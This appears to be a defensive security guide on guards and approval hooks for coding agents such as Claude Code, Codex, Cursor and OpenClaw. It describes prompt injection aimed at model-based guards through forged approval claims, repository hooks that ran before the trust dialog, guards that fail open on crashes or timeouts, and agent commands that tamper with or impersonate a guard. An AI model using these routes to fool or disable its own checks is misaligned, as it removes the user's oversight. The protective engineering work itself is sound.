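Claude Code also offers prompt hooks, in which a Claude model checks the tool call. The user writes an instruction, such as a rule against commands that read the `.env` file, and includes a placeholder for the details of the call. Claude Code replaces the placeholder with the full JSON, or adds the JSON at the end if there is no placeholder. It then sends everything to the model, which answers with `ok` set to true or false.

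The inserted JSON includes the command and the agent's description of it. Either can contain a prompt injection aimed at the guard, such as a claim that the user has already approved the action. The agent doesn't need to have bad intentions, because it may have copied the text from a web page or a file.

Quoting and encoding work for shells and JSON parsers because those programs follow fixed rules. No character inside a properly encoded JSON string can change the structure around it. A language model reads the instruction and the inspected text together, with no such rule to separate them, so both can affect its answer. Even if the text is correctly quoted and the JSON is valid, the model can still treat a false claim in that text as true.

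Marking the boundary of added text helps to a limited extent. When a hook adds text for the agent to read, Claude Code wraps it in a tag reserved for its own reminders. If the text contains the same tag, Claude Code changes the tag's first character so that the text can't close the wrapper, but the text inside can still persuade the agent.

Training also helps. Anthropic warns hook authors that text phrased like a system command can trigger Claude's defences, so that Claude shows the text to the user instead of acting on it. Datadog Security Labs says training can help models recognise and block malicious instructions, but that no model will ever resist all of them. This is a general judgement, not a measurement of how often an attacker can fool a guard.

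The damage also depends on what the guard model can do. A prompt hook answers once and has no tools, so a successful injection produces a wrong verdict but doesn't directly run anything. An agent hook, which Anthropic still labels experimental, can read and search files for up to 50 turns before deciding. It could open `package.json` to see what `npm test` runs, but each file it opens may contain more text written by a stranger.

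Users can reduce the risk by putting firm limits in Claude Code's deny rules, which a mistaken guard model can't override. A command hook that consults a model could also send only the command and leave out the agent's description, which is an easy place for a false claim. Comments in the command could still contain false claims.

### Hooks that arrive with a repository

A hostile repository can include its own hooks, so an attacker doesn't have to inject text into an existing one. Claude Code reads hooks from `.claude/settings.json`, which a team can store with its code so that everyone uses the same checks. If a stranger wrote that file, the shell runs the stranger's command as written. Quoting can't help, because it only stops inserted text from changing a command's meaning. In interactive sessions, the user relies on the trust dialog for protection.

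Until the user accepts, Claude Code does not run hooks, even those in the user's own settings. It also ignores the project's allow rules, which would let some calls run without a prompt. Deny and ask rules take effect immediately because they can only restrict the agent. In a Git repository, acceptance covers the whole repository except for any repositories nested inside it.

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) tested this boundary for the security company Check Point. *Caught in the Hook* describes the three flaws they reported to Anthropic. The hooks flaw, reported in July 2025, concerned a dialog that said Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". The researchers expected another prompt before any command ran, but after they accepted, a hook from the repository immediately opened the Calculator app. Anthropic responded in August with a clearer warning.

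Their next finding was more serious. A project could list MCP servers for Claude Code to start and approve those same servers in its settings. Claude Code then started them before the user answered the trust dialog, so the answer made no difference. Anthropic fixed this in September 2025.

CVE-2025-59536 refers to the MCP flaw, but it is easily mistaken for the hooks flaw because the same research covers both. Donenfeld and Vanunu's timeline lists a separate advisory for hooks. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also fits the MCP flaw, since it describes code that ran before the user accepted the dialog. INCIBE scores the flaw 8.7 and 8.8 under two versions of the severity scale. NIST's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) classifies it as code injection, a category broad enough to include a repository that supplies a whole command.

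The third flaw exposed the user's API key, the secret that identifies a paying customer to Anthropic. A project could change the address where Claude Code sent its requests, and Claude Code sent the key there before the user had accepted the folder as trusted. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as only 5.3. That seems low for a team, because Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a stolen key could give access to colleagues' files in the same workspace.

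Researchers and Anthropic found other ways around the dialog. GitLab describes one involving Yarn, a JavaScript package manager. The *Claude Code Changelog* (2026) from changelogs-info records another in the commands that produce the status line and file suggestions. The table lists the flaws that took effect before the user accepted a folder.

| What triggered the flaw | Effect before acceptance | Identifier or fix |
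| :- | :- | :- |
| Email address in the Git configuration | Could run code | CVE-2025-59041, fixed in 1.0.105 |
| Project settings that approved the project's own MCP servers | Started the servers | CVE-2025-59536, fixed in 1.0.111 |
| Yarn configuration | Could run code when Claude Code checked Yarn's version | CVE-2025-65099 |
| Project setting for the API address | Sent the user's API key to that address | CVE-2026-21852, fixed in December 2025 |
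| Status-line and file-suggestion commands | Could run without acceptance | Fixed in 2.1.51, February 2026 |

Only the email flaw involved interpolation. In the other cases, Claude Code acted on a project's files or on configured commands too early. That is harder to prevent with a single coding rule, because developers have to find everything that happens at startup and delay it.

### What trust covers after the user accepts

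Codex asks the user for a second decision before it runs a command hook. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) explains that, since version 0.129.0, Codex has computed a fingerprint of each command hook's definition and skipped the hook until the user reviews it. If the definition later changes, the user has to review it again. Hooks that an administrator manages are exempt.

Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* criticises Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI because trust in a folder also extends to later changes. A project that was safe when the user approved it can later pull in a malicious settings file without a new warning. Codex's hook review is an important exception because it catches new hook definitions, but the fingerprint doesn't cover the script that a definition names. If `check.sh` changes while the command that runs it stays the same, Codex doesn't ask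 for approval again, so Mindgard's criticism still applies to the script.

Users who inspect only hooks can also miss other ways for a project to run code. *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review*, from Datadog Security Labs, reports that a trusted project could make Codex 0.143.0 start a local MCP server before the user typed anything, without the review that hooks receive. In Claude Code 2.1.185, a project's settings could change where the harness looked for programs, so that it ran a file from the repository instead of Git. The company advises treating the decision to trust a project like the decision to run its setup script, and opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without valuable passwords or keys.

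Attackers have already used hooks this way. Datadog Security Labs cites three malicious packages on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, that installed Claude Code hooks. The hooks ran each time someone reopened an affected project. This is stronger evidence of practical danger than there is for forged approvals. Attackers have reason to prefer hooks, because a hook that the harness runs by design is easier to exploit than a channel between two programs.

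Non-interactive runs skip the trust dialog, so the project's hooks run immediately. If the user has never trusted the folder, Claude Code still ignores the project's allow rules and doesn't run hooks attached to its subagents (helper agents that the project defines). A stranger's repository therefore can't pre-approve a command for the agent, but it can run the same command through an ordinary hook.

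Anthropic offers several ways to restrict such a run, and they have different effects on the user's own guard:

- `--setting-sources user` ignores the project's settings files and its list of MCP servers. Ana's own settings still load, so this is the best choice if her guard is a hook in her user settings.
- `--settings '{"disableAllHooks": true}'` turns off the project's hooks but also Ana's guard. Hooks that an administrator manages keep running. Ana has to give this instruction for the run itself, because a project's settings can override the same choice in her user settings.
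- `--bare` ignores the project's hooks, skills, subagents and MCP servers, but still applies the environment variables in its settings files. Datadog Security Labs used one of those variables to make Claude Code run a repository's file in place of Git, so this option alone is a weak defence against a hostile project.

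## What happens when the guard fails or does not answer?

In most coding agents, an action can go ahead when the guard crashes, hangs or sends an answer the harness can't read. This is called failing open, and blocking the action instead is called failing closed.

A guard that fails open is secure only while it is available. An attacker who can stop it or slow it down doesn't need to forge an approval. A secret token doesn't help, because it protects only the answers that arrive. Without a sandbox, the test script that Ana's agent runs can usually stop her guard as easily as she can. Accidents have the same effect and are probably more common. If Ana mistypes the path to her guard's script, the guard never runs and her agent keeps working unchecked.

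However, failing open is weaker than an approval, because the harness treats the call as if Ana had no guard, and her other permission rules still apply.

### Claude Code's response to each failure

Claude Code fails open by default in nearly every case. Since version 2.1.295, users can change this for a command or HTTP hook by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`. The table gives the behavior Anthropic documents for PreToolUse hooks. "Continues" means the call goes on to the normal permission checks.

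| What the guard does | Default | With `onFailure: "block"` |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Exits with 0 and prints a valid decision | Applies the decision | Same |
| Exits with 0 and prints nothing or plain text | Continues | Continues |
| Exits with 0 and prints malformed JSON | Continues, with an error notice | Blocks |
| Exits with 2 | Blocks, even if the output says "allow" | Same |
| Exits with any other code and prints no JSON | Continues, with an error notice | Blocks |
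| Exits with any other code and prints a valid decision | Applies the decision | Blocks |
| Can't start because the script is missing | Continues, with an error notice | Blocks |
| Reaches its time limit, 600 seconds by default | Continues | Blocks |
| Refuses the HTTP connection | Continues | Blocks |
| Replies with an HTTP status outside 200–299 | Continues | Blocks |

Exit code 1 is the easiest to get wrong. Unix programs conventionally use it to report failure, and a Python script that crashes normally exits with it. But in Claude Code, a guard that exits with 1 and prints no decision doesn't stop the call. Some unofficial guides get this wrong. The Prompt Shelf's *Claude Code Hooks*, for example, says that any non-zero code blocks the operation. A guard that follows this advice could exit with 1 on every dangerous command without stopping any of them.

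The ten-minute limit matters when a person has to answer. Suppose Ana's hook opens a window to ask her about a deletion while she is at lunch. After ten minutes, Claude Code cancels the hook, discards its output and moves on to the normal checks. The default limit is 30 seconds for prompt hooks and 60 seconds for agent hooks.

A guard can also answer too late even within the time limit. If a hook's script hands the decision to a background process and then exits, Claude Code soon stops reading the hook's output. A refusal that the background process prints after that has no effect.

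### When the normal checks involve a person

The outcome then depends on the session's permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that change files, run shell commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. So if the guard fails, Ana usually makes the decision. But if she has told Claude Code not to ask again about `npm test`, it runs the tests without asking her.

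In auto mode, the classifier reviews the call and may stop an obviously destructive command, but it doesn't enforce rules that exist only in Ana's guard. The `dontAsk` mode denies calls that would need a prompt. The `bypassPermissions` mode approves nearly every call that reaches it, so the guard that failed may have been the only check.

That mode was common in mid-2026. Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in it, and that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Auto mode has since become the default, so the share may have fallen.

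Even when a prompt appears, the person answering it may be a weak substitute for a guard that checks every command. Users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests, compared with 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, though most requests may have been harmless and people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Limits of the `onFailure` setting

A local HTTP guard that fails closed could have these settings:

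```json
{
  "type": "http",
  "url": "http://localhost:8080/check",
  "timeout": 30,
  "onFailure": "block"
}
```

If the service on port 8080 crashes, Claude Code blocks the agent's matching calls until Ana restarts it. With the shorter time limit, a stalled guard delays each call by half a minute instead of ten minutes.

The setting doesn't protect against an answer that looks valid. An impostor on the guard's port can still reply "allow", or return an empty response with status 200, which Claude Code treats as no decision. Stray text can accidentally cause the same problem. If Ana's shell prints a greeting when it starts and her script then prints a JSON refusal, Claude Code reads the whole output as plain text and continues. Having the script exit with code 2 avoids this.

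The setting has no effect in two situations:

- On events that fire when an agent is about to stop, go idle or mark a task complete, blocking would send Claude back to work, and Claude can't repair a hook that won't run.
- Hooks that run in the background can't block, because Claude Code doesn't wait for them.

The setting is also unavailable for prompt hooks, agent hooks and hooks that call an MCP tool. If an MCP tool reports an error or its server isn't connected, the agent's call continues.

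`onFailure` also does nothing if Claude Code never tries to start the hook. For example, a hook for all the tools of an MCP server called `memory` needs the pattern `mcp__memory__.*`. The shorter `mcp__memory` matches no tool, so the guard never runs and Claude Code reports no failure.

Hooks can fail closed without the `onFailure` setting in two cases. If an application built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for running Claude agents from other programs, registers one of its own functions as a PreToolUse hook, Claude Code blocks the call when that function times out. On Windows computers without Git Bash, a failed shell-form hook can also block the call. That protection disappears once someone installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds it, so a user who depends on it should set `onFailure` explicitly.

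### Defaults in other harnesses

Codex mostly fails open too. According to *Codex CLI Hooks*, an unofficial guide (Vaughan, 2026), the operation proceeds if a hook crashes, times out or returns invalid JSON. OpenAI's *Hooks* states that Codex doesn't yet support "ask" as an answer from a PreToolUse hook, so it marks the hook as failed and continues with the call. A guard written for Claude Code that returns "ask" to bring in a person could therefore let the call proceed in Codex without anyone being asked. Hooks on permission requests, however, fail closed if they return any of a few fields reserved for future use.

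Cursor's *Hooks* describes the same default for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. If a hook crashes, times out or returns invalid JSON, the action goes through unless the user has set `failClosed` to true. In Gemini CLI, exit code 2 blocks the action. Any other failure code produces a warning and the interaction proceeds, according to Google's *Gemini CLI hooks*. Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, has a `strict` option that turns hook failures into denials, but it is off by default.

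GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, is stricter about hook failures other than timeouts. If a command hook that checks tool calls crashes or exits with any non-zero code, Copilot denies the call, even if the hook printed "allow". But timeouts fail open, even for hooks that an administrator installed, and HTTP hooks fail open on every kind of error. In Copilot's cloud version, all tool permissions are granted in advance, so no prompt appears if the hook times out.

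| Harness | Guard failures that don't block by default | Default time limit | How to fail closed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | Nearly all | 600 seconds | `onFailure: "block"` |
| Codex | Crash, timeout, invalid or unsupported answer | 600 seconds | Exit with 2 from the script |
| Cursor | Crash, timeout, invalid JSON | Depends on the platform | `failClosed: true` |
| Gemini CLI | Exit codes other than 0 and 2 | 60 seconds | Exit with 2 from the script |
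| Copilot | Timeout, unreadable output, any HTTP failure | 30 seconds | Automatic for crashes and non-zero exits of command hooks |

A script for Codex or Gemini CLI can catch its own errors and exit with 2, as Google's *Hooks on Gemini CLI* recommends, but this doesn't help if the script never starts.

These differences matter more because harnesses share configuration. Copilot's command-line version also reads hooks from a repository's `.claude/settings.json`. If a guard in that file crashes with exit code 1 and prints nothing, Copilot denies the call, but Claude Code continues by default. A team that tested the guard only in Copilot would wrongly expect such a crash to block the call for colleagues who use Claude Code.

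When OpenClaw needs a person's approval for a command but can't reach any approval interface, its `askFallback` setting determines what happens. The default is `deny`, which blocks the command, according to OpenClaw's documentation from July 2026. Users can instead choose `allowlist`, which permits only commands they have already listed, or `full`, which permits everything. If an interface is available but nobody answers, the request expires after 30 minutes by default, and OpenClaw reports the timeout to the agent as a denial.

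This strictness helps only users who have turned approvals on. The April version of the documentation described a default setup with no prompts and a fallback of `full`, but gave `deny` as the fallback elsewhere on the same page. Anyone who installed OpenClaw around then should check the policy in force on their machine.

### A halted agent or an unnoticed gap

The argument for failing open is that hooks break often and for mundane reasons. In *Hook Gotchas*, Vaughan (2026) attributes Codex's behavior to the assumption that users would rather have a working agent with a broken hook than an agent that is completely stuck. An example hook in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, uses a language model to review actions. If the model can't produce a valid decision, the hook allows the action so that an internal error never blocks the agent. Failing open is sensible for a hook that formats code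 or gives advice, but it is harder to defend for a guard, because the agent then continues unchecked.

If a guard fails closed, a fault outside it can stop an agent from running any shell commands, as happened in Cursor in July 2026. *Agent Shell hard-locks*, a report on Cursor's forum, describes a guard for shell commands with `failClosed` turned on. The guard's script worked and normally finished in about a second, but a bug inside Cursor sometimes prevented any hook from starting. Cursor then blocked every shell command until the user reloaded the window or the fault cleared. One window's log contained 163 such errors.

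The user wrote that turning hooks off would have restored the agent, but they kept the guard on for safety. A less patient user might have removed it, and a setting meant to make the agent safer would then have left it with no guard. Cursor's staff agreed that an internal fault shouldn't count as a refusal by the hook. They later fixed the cause, though Cursor still blocks the command if a hook can't start. Blocking seems right for a security guard, since nothing has checked the command, but the harness could retry the hook and tell the user plainly that the guard is broken.

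Failing open draws fewer complaints because its failures are easy to miss. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, another report on the forum, a guard tried to refuse a `git push` but produced malformed JSON, and Cursor ran the command. A staff member called failing open "the wrong default" for security hooks. Claude Code shows an error notice in the transcript, but a user may scroll past it, and there may be nobody watching an unattended run.

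People who see approvals only as protection against accidents also have reason to fail closed, because a mistyped path is an accident. Failing closed disrupts less work if the guard covers only risky actions. If Ana's fail-closed hook runs only for deletions and pushes, a crash in the hook blocks those actions, but her agent can still edit files and run tests.

### Breaking the guard on purpose

Anthropic suggests a test for a hook with `onFailure` set to `"block"`. The user leaves the hook's script missing and asks Claude to run a harmless command such as `ls`. Claude Code should refuse and report that it is blocking because of `onFailure`. That message distinguishes the block from one caused by a deny rule or the model's own caution. Without the setting, `ls` runs even though the script is missing.

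Ana can test other failures with the same command:

- Make the script exit with 1.
- Make it exit with 0 and print invalid JSON that starts with `{` and ends with `}`, such as `{oops}`. If either brace is missing, Claude Code reads the output as plain text, which doesn't count as a failure.
- Make it wait longer than its time limit, after shortening the limit to a few seconds.
- For an HTTP guard, stop the service, then restart it and have it return status 500, a general server error.

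She should then repair the guard and check that it allows a permitted command and refuses a forbidden one, because a guard that is always broken would pass every failure test.

These tests have to run inside the real harness. Google recommends running a hook by hand with sample input and checking its exit code, which quickly finds mistakes in the script. But *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails* describes a Cursor guard that correctly refused commands in manual tests and allowed them in real use. On Windows, Cursor added an invisible character to the start of the JSON, so the script failed to parse it and the script's error handler returned "allow". The harness then receives a well-formed approval, which `failClosed` doesn't reliably catch, so a guard's error handler should refuse the call.

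Updates can change the results. In May 2026, a user reported in *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed* that Cursor had started blocking actions when a hook returned `null`, an empty JSON value that earlier versions had accepted as permission. That change made Cursor stricter, but an update could also let through actions that were previously blocked, so Ana should repeat the tests whenever she updates the harness or moves the guard to another operating system.

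## Which authentication methods suit a small local monitor?

For a monitor that one person runs on one laptop, a pipe created by the harness is usually enough, because no other program can connect to it. A monitor that has to stay running can use a socket file that only its owner can open. A monitor that listens on a port needs a secret token and must also check web requests.

None of these stops the agent's own commands from tampering with the guard, because those commands run under the owner's account. Preventing this tampering requires a sandbox, a separate account or settings that only an administrator can change.

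### Inherited pipes

A command hook inherits its pipes from Claude Code. These pipes identify the guard's caller as the program that started it, so there is no secret to store or leak.

Codex's app-server, which other applications use to run Codex and answer its permission requests, uses the same arrangement by default. The VS Code extension, for example, starts the app-server as a child process. *The Codex App Server* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that this connection needs no authentication because client and server "share a process boundary". More precisely, no other client can connect because the extension created the pipes.

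A command hook starts afresh for every tool call, so a guard that loads a large model would delay each call, and a guard that needs to remember earlier decisions has to keep them in a file. Pipes also provide no way to check that the hook's script is still the one Ana wrote.

### A socket file that only its owner can open

On macOS and Linux, a guard can set its socket file's permission mode to 0600, which lets the owner read and write and gives other ordinary users no access. Each account also has a number called a user ID. When a program connects, the guard can get that program's user ID from the operating system, so the program can't fake it.

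The user ID check catches mistakes in the file's permissions. The folder that contains the socket should be private too. In a shared folder, another user's program could create a socket at the expected path while the guard isn't running and wait for the harness to connect.

The client can also check the guard's account and refuse a guard that runs under the wrong one. This is a simple way to get mutual authentication, in which each side verifies the other, without a secret.

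With Claude Code, this requires a small command hook that connects to the socket. But the guard can't distinguish the harness from a test script, because all of Ana's programs share her user ID.

### A bearer token

A port has no file permissions, so a guard on a port usually relies on a bearer token, a random secret that admits whoever presents it. An HTTP hook in Claude Code can send one in a header:

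```json
{
  "type": "http",
  "url": "http://localhost:8080/check",
  "headers": { "Authorization": "Bearer $MY_TOKEN" },
  "allowedEnvVars": ["MY_TOKEN"]
}
```

Claude Code takes the token from the environment variable `MY_TOKEN`. According to Anthropic, it fills in only the variables listed in `allowedEnvVars` and replaces any others with empty text. If Ana forgets to set `allowedEnvVars`, her guard receives an empty token, which it must reject.

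The token lets the guard verify the harness. It doesn't help the harness detect a fake guard, which is the greater danger for an HTTP hook, because Claude Code sends the token to whatever program holds port 8080.

The token matters more in Codex, where the agent's side is the server. The app-server can accept WebSocket connections, an option that OpenAI's *Codex App Server* called experimental and unsupported in April 2026. A client can answer approval requests, and it can also run a shell command outside the sandbox with full access. The server offers two kinds of token:

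- A capability token is a random secret. The server can store just its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover a long random token.
- A signed bearer token is a short text carrying a signature made with a shared secret. The server can require a particular issuer and audience (the service the token is meant for). The signature covers the token and not the requests sent with it, so anyone who copies a token can use it until it expires.

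Codex checks the token before it accepts any other message. But in April, authentication was off by default, even for addresses that other computers could reach. OpenAI told users to turn it on before exposing such an address.

OpenAI recommends storing the token in a file that only the user can read. Putting it on the command line is riskier, because programs can often see each other's command lines. According to OpenAI, Codex's client sends tokens only over encrypted connections or to localhost. That protects against eavesdroppers on a network, but a fake server on localhost would still receive the token.

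### How long the secret has to be

If a secret has N equally likely values and an attacker can try r of them per second, the average time to find it is

T = N / (2r).

The 2 is there because an attacker finds the right value, on average, halfway through the list. The table assumes 100 tries a second.

| Secret | Possible values | Average time to guess |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Six-digit code | 1,000,000 | 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes |
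| 128-bit random token | 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 5 × 10²⁸ years |

A local program may make far more than 100 guesses a second. At a million a second, it would take half a second on average to guess the six-digit code, but still about 5 × 10²⁴ years to guess the token. The token is only this hard to guess if a secure random generator produced it.

A short code can be secure enough if the guard limits wrong guesses. If the guard cancels the code after five tries, an attacker has a 5 in 1,000,000 chance of guessing it. If it instead keeps the same code and makes callers wait a minute after every five tries, the attacker needs about 69 days on average. The limit must also cover callers on localhost. OpenClaw's gateway exempted them until the ClawJacked fix.

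A limit lets a hostile program lock Ana out by using up the five tries. Short codes are best kept for pairing, when a person has to read or type the secret once. The two programs can then agree on a long token for everything else.

### Host and origin checks

Header checks keep out websites but not native programs. They take only a few lines of code, and they still work if the token leaks to a web page.

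A guard that never expects a browser can use a stricter rule than a list of permitted origins. It can refuse every request that has an Origin header, as OpenAI describes for Codex's listener. Ana's guard could therefore accept a request only if it meets four conditions:

- It is labelled as JSON, as Claude Code's hook requests are.
- Its Host header is `localhost:8080`.
- It has no Origin header.
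- It contains the right token.

She should test this with the real harness, since an update could change the headers that the harness sends.

### A keyed hash

A program can prove that it knows a secret without sending it. A hash function H turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length, and a keyed hash mixes a secret key K into the calculation. The standard construction is called HMAC:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K′ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K′ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m)).

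Here m is the message, K′ is the key K adjusted to the hash function's block size, and opad and ipad are two fixed patterns. The symbol ⊕ means bitwise XOR, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The outer hash is needed because, with functions such as SHA-256, someone who saw one valid result of a simple H(K ‖ m) could calculate a valid result for a longer message without knowing the key.

In a challenge and response, the guard sends the harness a nonce, a random number for one use. The harness answers with its request and

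HMAC(K, nonce ‖ request).

The guard repeats the calculation and compares the results. If anyone has changed the request, the results won't match. A recording of an old request also fails, because its nonce is out of date.

For mutual authentication, the harness also sends a nonce of its own, and the guard returns its decision with

HMAC(K, "answer" ‖ harness nonce ‖ request ‖ decision).

A program that has merely taken the guard's port can't calculate this value, so the harness can reject its "allow". The label "answer" prevents an impostor from returning the harness's own hash as if it came from the guard. Each field also needs a fixed length or an unambiguous separator, so that different sets of fields can't produce the same joined text.

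Anthropic lists no setting for making an HTTP hook check such a hash. Ana would have to write a command hook that sends the request, verifies the answer and exits with status 2 if the answer is wrong. That takes more code than a bearer token, and the extra code could introduce mistakes into the guard.

### OpenClaw's socket on the Mac

OpenClaw combines several of these methods on the socket between its background service and its Mac application. OpenClaw's *macOS IPC* lists file mode 0600, a check of the caller's user ID, a keyed hash and a short time limit.

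It gives more detail about a second socket, which a command-line tool uses to change the application's connections. There the sender calculates

HMAC-SHA256(token, nonce, time, request)

over the exact bytes of the request, and the application accepts the message for 15 seconds. Both programs read the same computer's clock, so a short limit causes little trouble.

Suppose Ana's agent wants to run `node clean.js`, a script that deletes old build files from the `shop` folder. An exchange over the approvals socket goes like this:

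1. The background service writes out the request and adds a nonce and the time. It calculates the keyed hash and sends everything as one message.
2. The application asks macOS for the caller's user ID and refuses the request if the ID isn't Ana's.
3. It checks that the message is recent, repeats the hash calculation and compares the results.
4. If Ana's policy requires approval, the application shows her the command, its folder, the agent's identifier and the full path of the program.
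5. After she approves, the application checks the policy again, in case someone withdrew permission while the prompt was open. It then rechecks the program and the folder immediately before it starts the command.
6. The application returns the output. If the reply gets lost, the service reports the outcome as unknown and doesn't send the command again, because a second run could do damage.

The sender includes the nonce in its only message, so the application never issues a challenge, although OpenClaw calls this a challenge and response. A copied message could remain valid until the time limit unless the application records the nonces it has received. *macOS IPC* doesn't mention such a record. The risk is small on an owner-only socket, but a developer who uses the same scheme on a port should have the listener either issue the nonce or keep a list of recent ones.

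The scheme also authenticates messages in only one direction. The documented replies on the command-line tool's socket contain a result or an error, but no keyed hash. The tool identifies the application by the socket's location in Ana's private folder, which is adequate protection against other users.

OpenClaw's early documentation described the approvals socket as planned, but OpenClaw had dropped that word by February 2026. The design plan suggested a time limit of about ten seconds, with limits on message size and request rate.

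OpenClaw's code change *fix(macos): harden exec approval socket auth* shows a working version that rejects expired requests. The change made the hash comparison take the same time whether or not the hashes match. An ordinary comparison stops at the first wrong character, so its duration can reveal how much of a guess was right. In late November 2026, *macOS IPC* described the socket as the current route for commands on the Mac, with the token now stored in a local database.

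The keyed hash adds less protection on an owner-only socket than on a port, because a program that passes the socket's user ID check can usually read the token as well. The exception is a sandboxed program that can reach the socket but can't read the token's file. For a small guard on a computer without such programs, the owner-only socket provides most of the protection.

### Binding an approval to one action

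Authentication shows who sent an answer, but binding is needed to fix what the answer permits. The GhostApproval report of July 2026 and five security advisories of October 2026 show that an agent's action can differ from the one a person approved.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on systems that run agents, describes an approval as "a capability with a narrow lifetime". The system prepares an exact description of the action and hashes it. The person's approval then records that hash, the approver's identity, the time of issue, an expiry time and a single-use nonce. In the lecture's example, the approval lasts 15 minutes.

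The description also includes preconditions, which are facts that must still hold when the action runs. For a teacher who approves a make-up quiz, one precondition is that no student has attempted it yet. The system checks the preconditions again just before the action runs, and if anything has changed, it prepares a new request instead of using the old approval.

A guard for a coding agent needs similar fields:

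| Field | What can go wrong without it |
| :- | :- |
| Full path of the program and exact arguments | `node` starts a different program from the one Ana expected |
| Working folder | The same command deletes files in another project |
| Environment variables | A variable changes how the command behaves |
| Hash of the script | Someone edits `clean.js` while Ana reads the prompt |
| Computer, agent and session | An approval meant for a laptop works on a server |
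| Approver | The log doesn't show who answered |
| Expiry time and nonce | Yesterday's approval lets the command run again today |

OpenClaw covers most of the fields that describe the command. It prepares one plan for the run before asking for approval and uses that stored plan afterwards. According to OpenClaw, the gateway also rejects the run if the agent or session no longer matches.

GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026) reports that an approval intended for one machine could be used on another under the same gateway. At first, the approval had no field identifying the machine. A developer who tests with only one machine can easily forget to include it.

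OpenClaw can refuse to run a script that changed after approval only if it can identify which file to check. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* describes a fix in version 2026.3.11 that made OpenClaw refuse commands of this kind unless it can identify exactly one local file. According to OpenClaw, package scripts are among the cases it can't resolve, so it would probably refuse Ana's `npm test` if the run depended on her approval. For these cases, OpenClaw recommends a sandbox, a separate machine or an explicit decision to trust the command.

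That is strict, but safer than an approval that seems to cover more than it does. OpenClaw also says it doesn't model every way an interpreter can load code. If `clean.js` loads `helpers.js`, the binding covers only `clean.js`.

Hooks in Claude Code tie each answer to its call without extra fields, because Claude Code waits for the answer on the same pipe or web request that carried the question. This link doesn't cover the contents of files that the command will read, and those files have more time to change if a person takes several minutes to answer.

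### Code signatures

A signature check can distinguish two programs that run under one account. Mac developers sign their applications with a certificate, and a program that receives a connection can use macOS to check who signed the program connecting to it. OpenClaw uses this check for PeekabooBridge, a socket through which other programs can control windows and buttons on the screen. It requires a connecting program to have one exact application identifier and a signature from Peekaboo's official signers.

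The developer needs a certificate, a careful release process and separate code for each operating system. Unsigned test builds fail the signature check, so PeekabooBridge has a debug-only switch that lets unsigned programs under the same account connect.

Signatures work poorly for small guards and hooks because these are often scripts. A Python or JavaScript program runs inside an interpreter, and the signature identifies the interpreter, which would also run a hostile script. A signature also doesn't show who told the program to act. If a genuine command-line client accepts instructions from any of Ana's programs, her test script can start that client and make the request through it.

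### When the impostor shares the user's account

A token in Ana's private files doesn't stop the agent's test script, which can read those files too. A keyed hash has the same weakness, because the script can read the key and calculate valid hashes. An environment variable is no safer by default, since programs normally pass their environment to the commands they start.

**A sandbox** runs the agent's commands without some of Ana's permissions, so a secret can be kept from them. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and isn't available on native Windows. According to Anthropic, it prevents shell commands from changing Claude Code's settings files, the project's `.claude/hooks` folder and most of the user's `.claude` folder. It doesn't protect a guard's script stored elsewhere in the project. By default, sandboxed commands also can't connect directly to a server on a localhost port.

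Several details matter for a guard:

- Sandboxed commands can read most files on the computer, including the token's. Ana has to list the file and the variable under `sandbox.credentials` to hide them.
- On Linux, blocking socket files requires an optional component called a seccomp filter.
- On macOS, the setting `allowLocalBinding` opens every localhost port to sandboxed commands.
- If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless `failIfUnavailable` is on.
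- Claude can ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents this.

Hooks run outside this sandbox, which separates the guard from the commands it checks. Anthropic notes that containers and virtual machines enclose the whole harness, including its hooks. A guard that must stay out of the agent's reach would then need to run outside the container or virtual machine.

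**Managed settings** protect the instruction to run the guard. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, an administrator can place these settings in a system folder, such as `/etc/claude-code/` on Linux, and user and project settings can't override them. With `allowManagedHooksOnly`, Claude Code ignores hooks from the user, the project and most plugins, so a hostile repository can't add its own hooks.

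Ana can do this on her own laptop with her administrator password. The agent doesn't have that password, so its commands can't remove the hook. The protection fails if her account can use administrator rights without a password. She should also keep the hook's script in a folder that only an administrator can change, because protecting the settings doesn't protect the script.

If the value of `allowManagedHooksOnly` in the managed settings file is invalid, Claude Code treats it as true. But if the whole file is invalid JSON, Claude Code ignores all of it, so one missing bracket can remove the guard. By default, Claude Code uses only the highest-ranked source of managed settings, so an organisation's settings from a server can replace a file on the laptop. The `/status` command shows which source is in use.

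The University of Vermont tells its staff that they can't override a managed deny rule but can let sandboxed commands read more files. An administrator can prevent the expanded access with `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`.

A managed hook still runs under Ana's account, so her other programs can stop its process. If the hook fails closed, stopping it blocks the agent's call.

**A separate account** protects the running guard as well. If an administrator installs the guard as a service under an account called `guard`, Ana's ordinary programs can't change its files or end its process. The guard's socket has to accept connections from her account, but only `guard` or an administrator should be able to replace the socket file.

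A managed hook can then connect and check that the process it reaches runs under the user ID of `guard`. The test script can't obtain that ID, so it can't pose as the guard, and the check needs no secret. If the guard has to use a port, it can sign its answers with a private key that only it can read. The hook verifies them with the public key, which can't create signatures. A shared HMAC key would be useless here because the hook would have to read it as Ana, and any other process running as Ana could then read it too.

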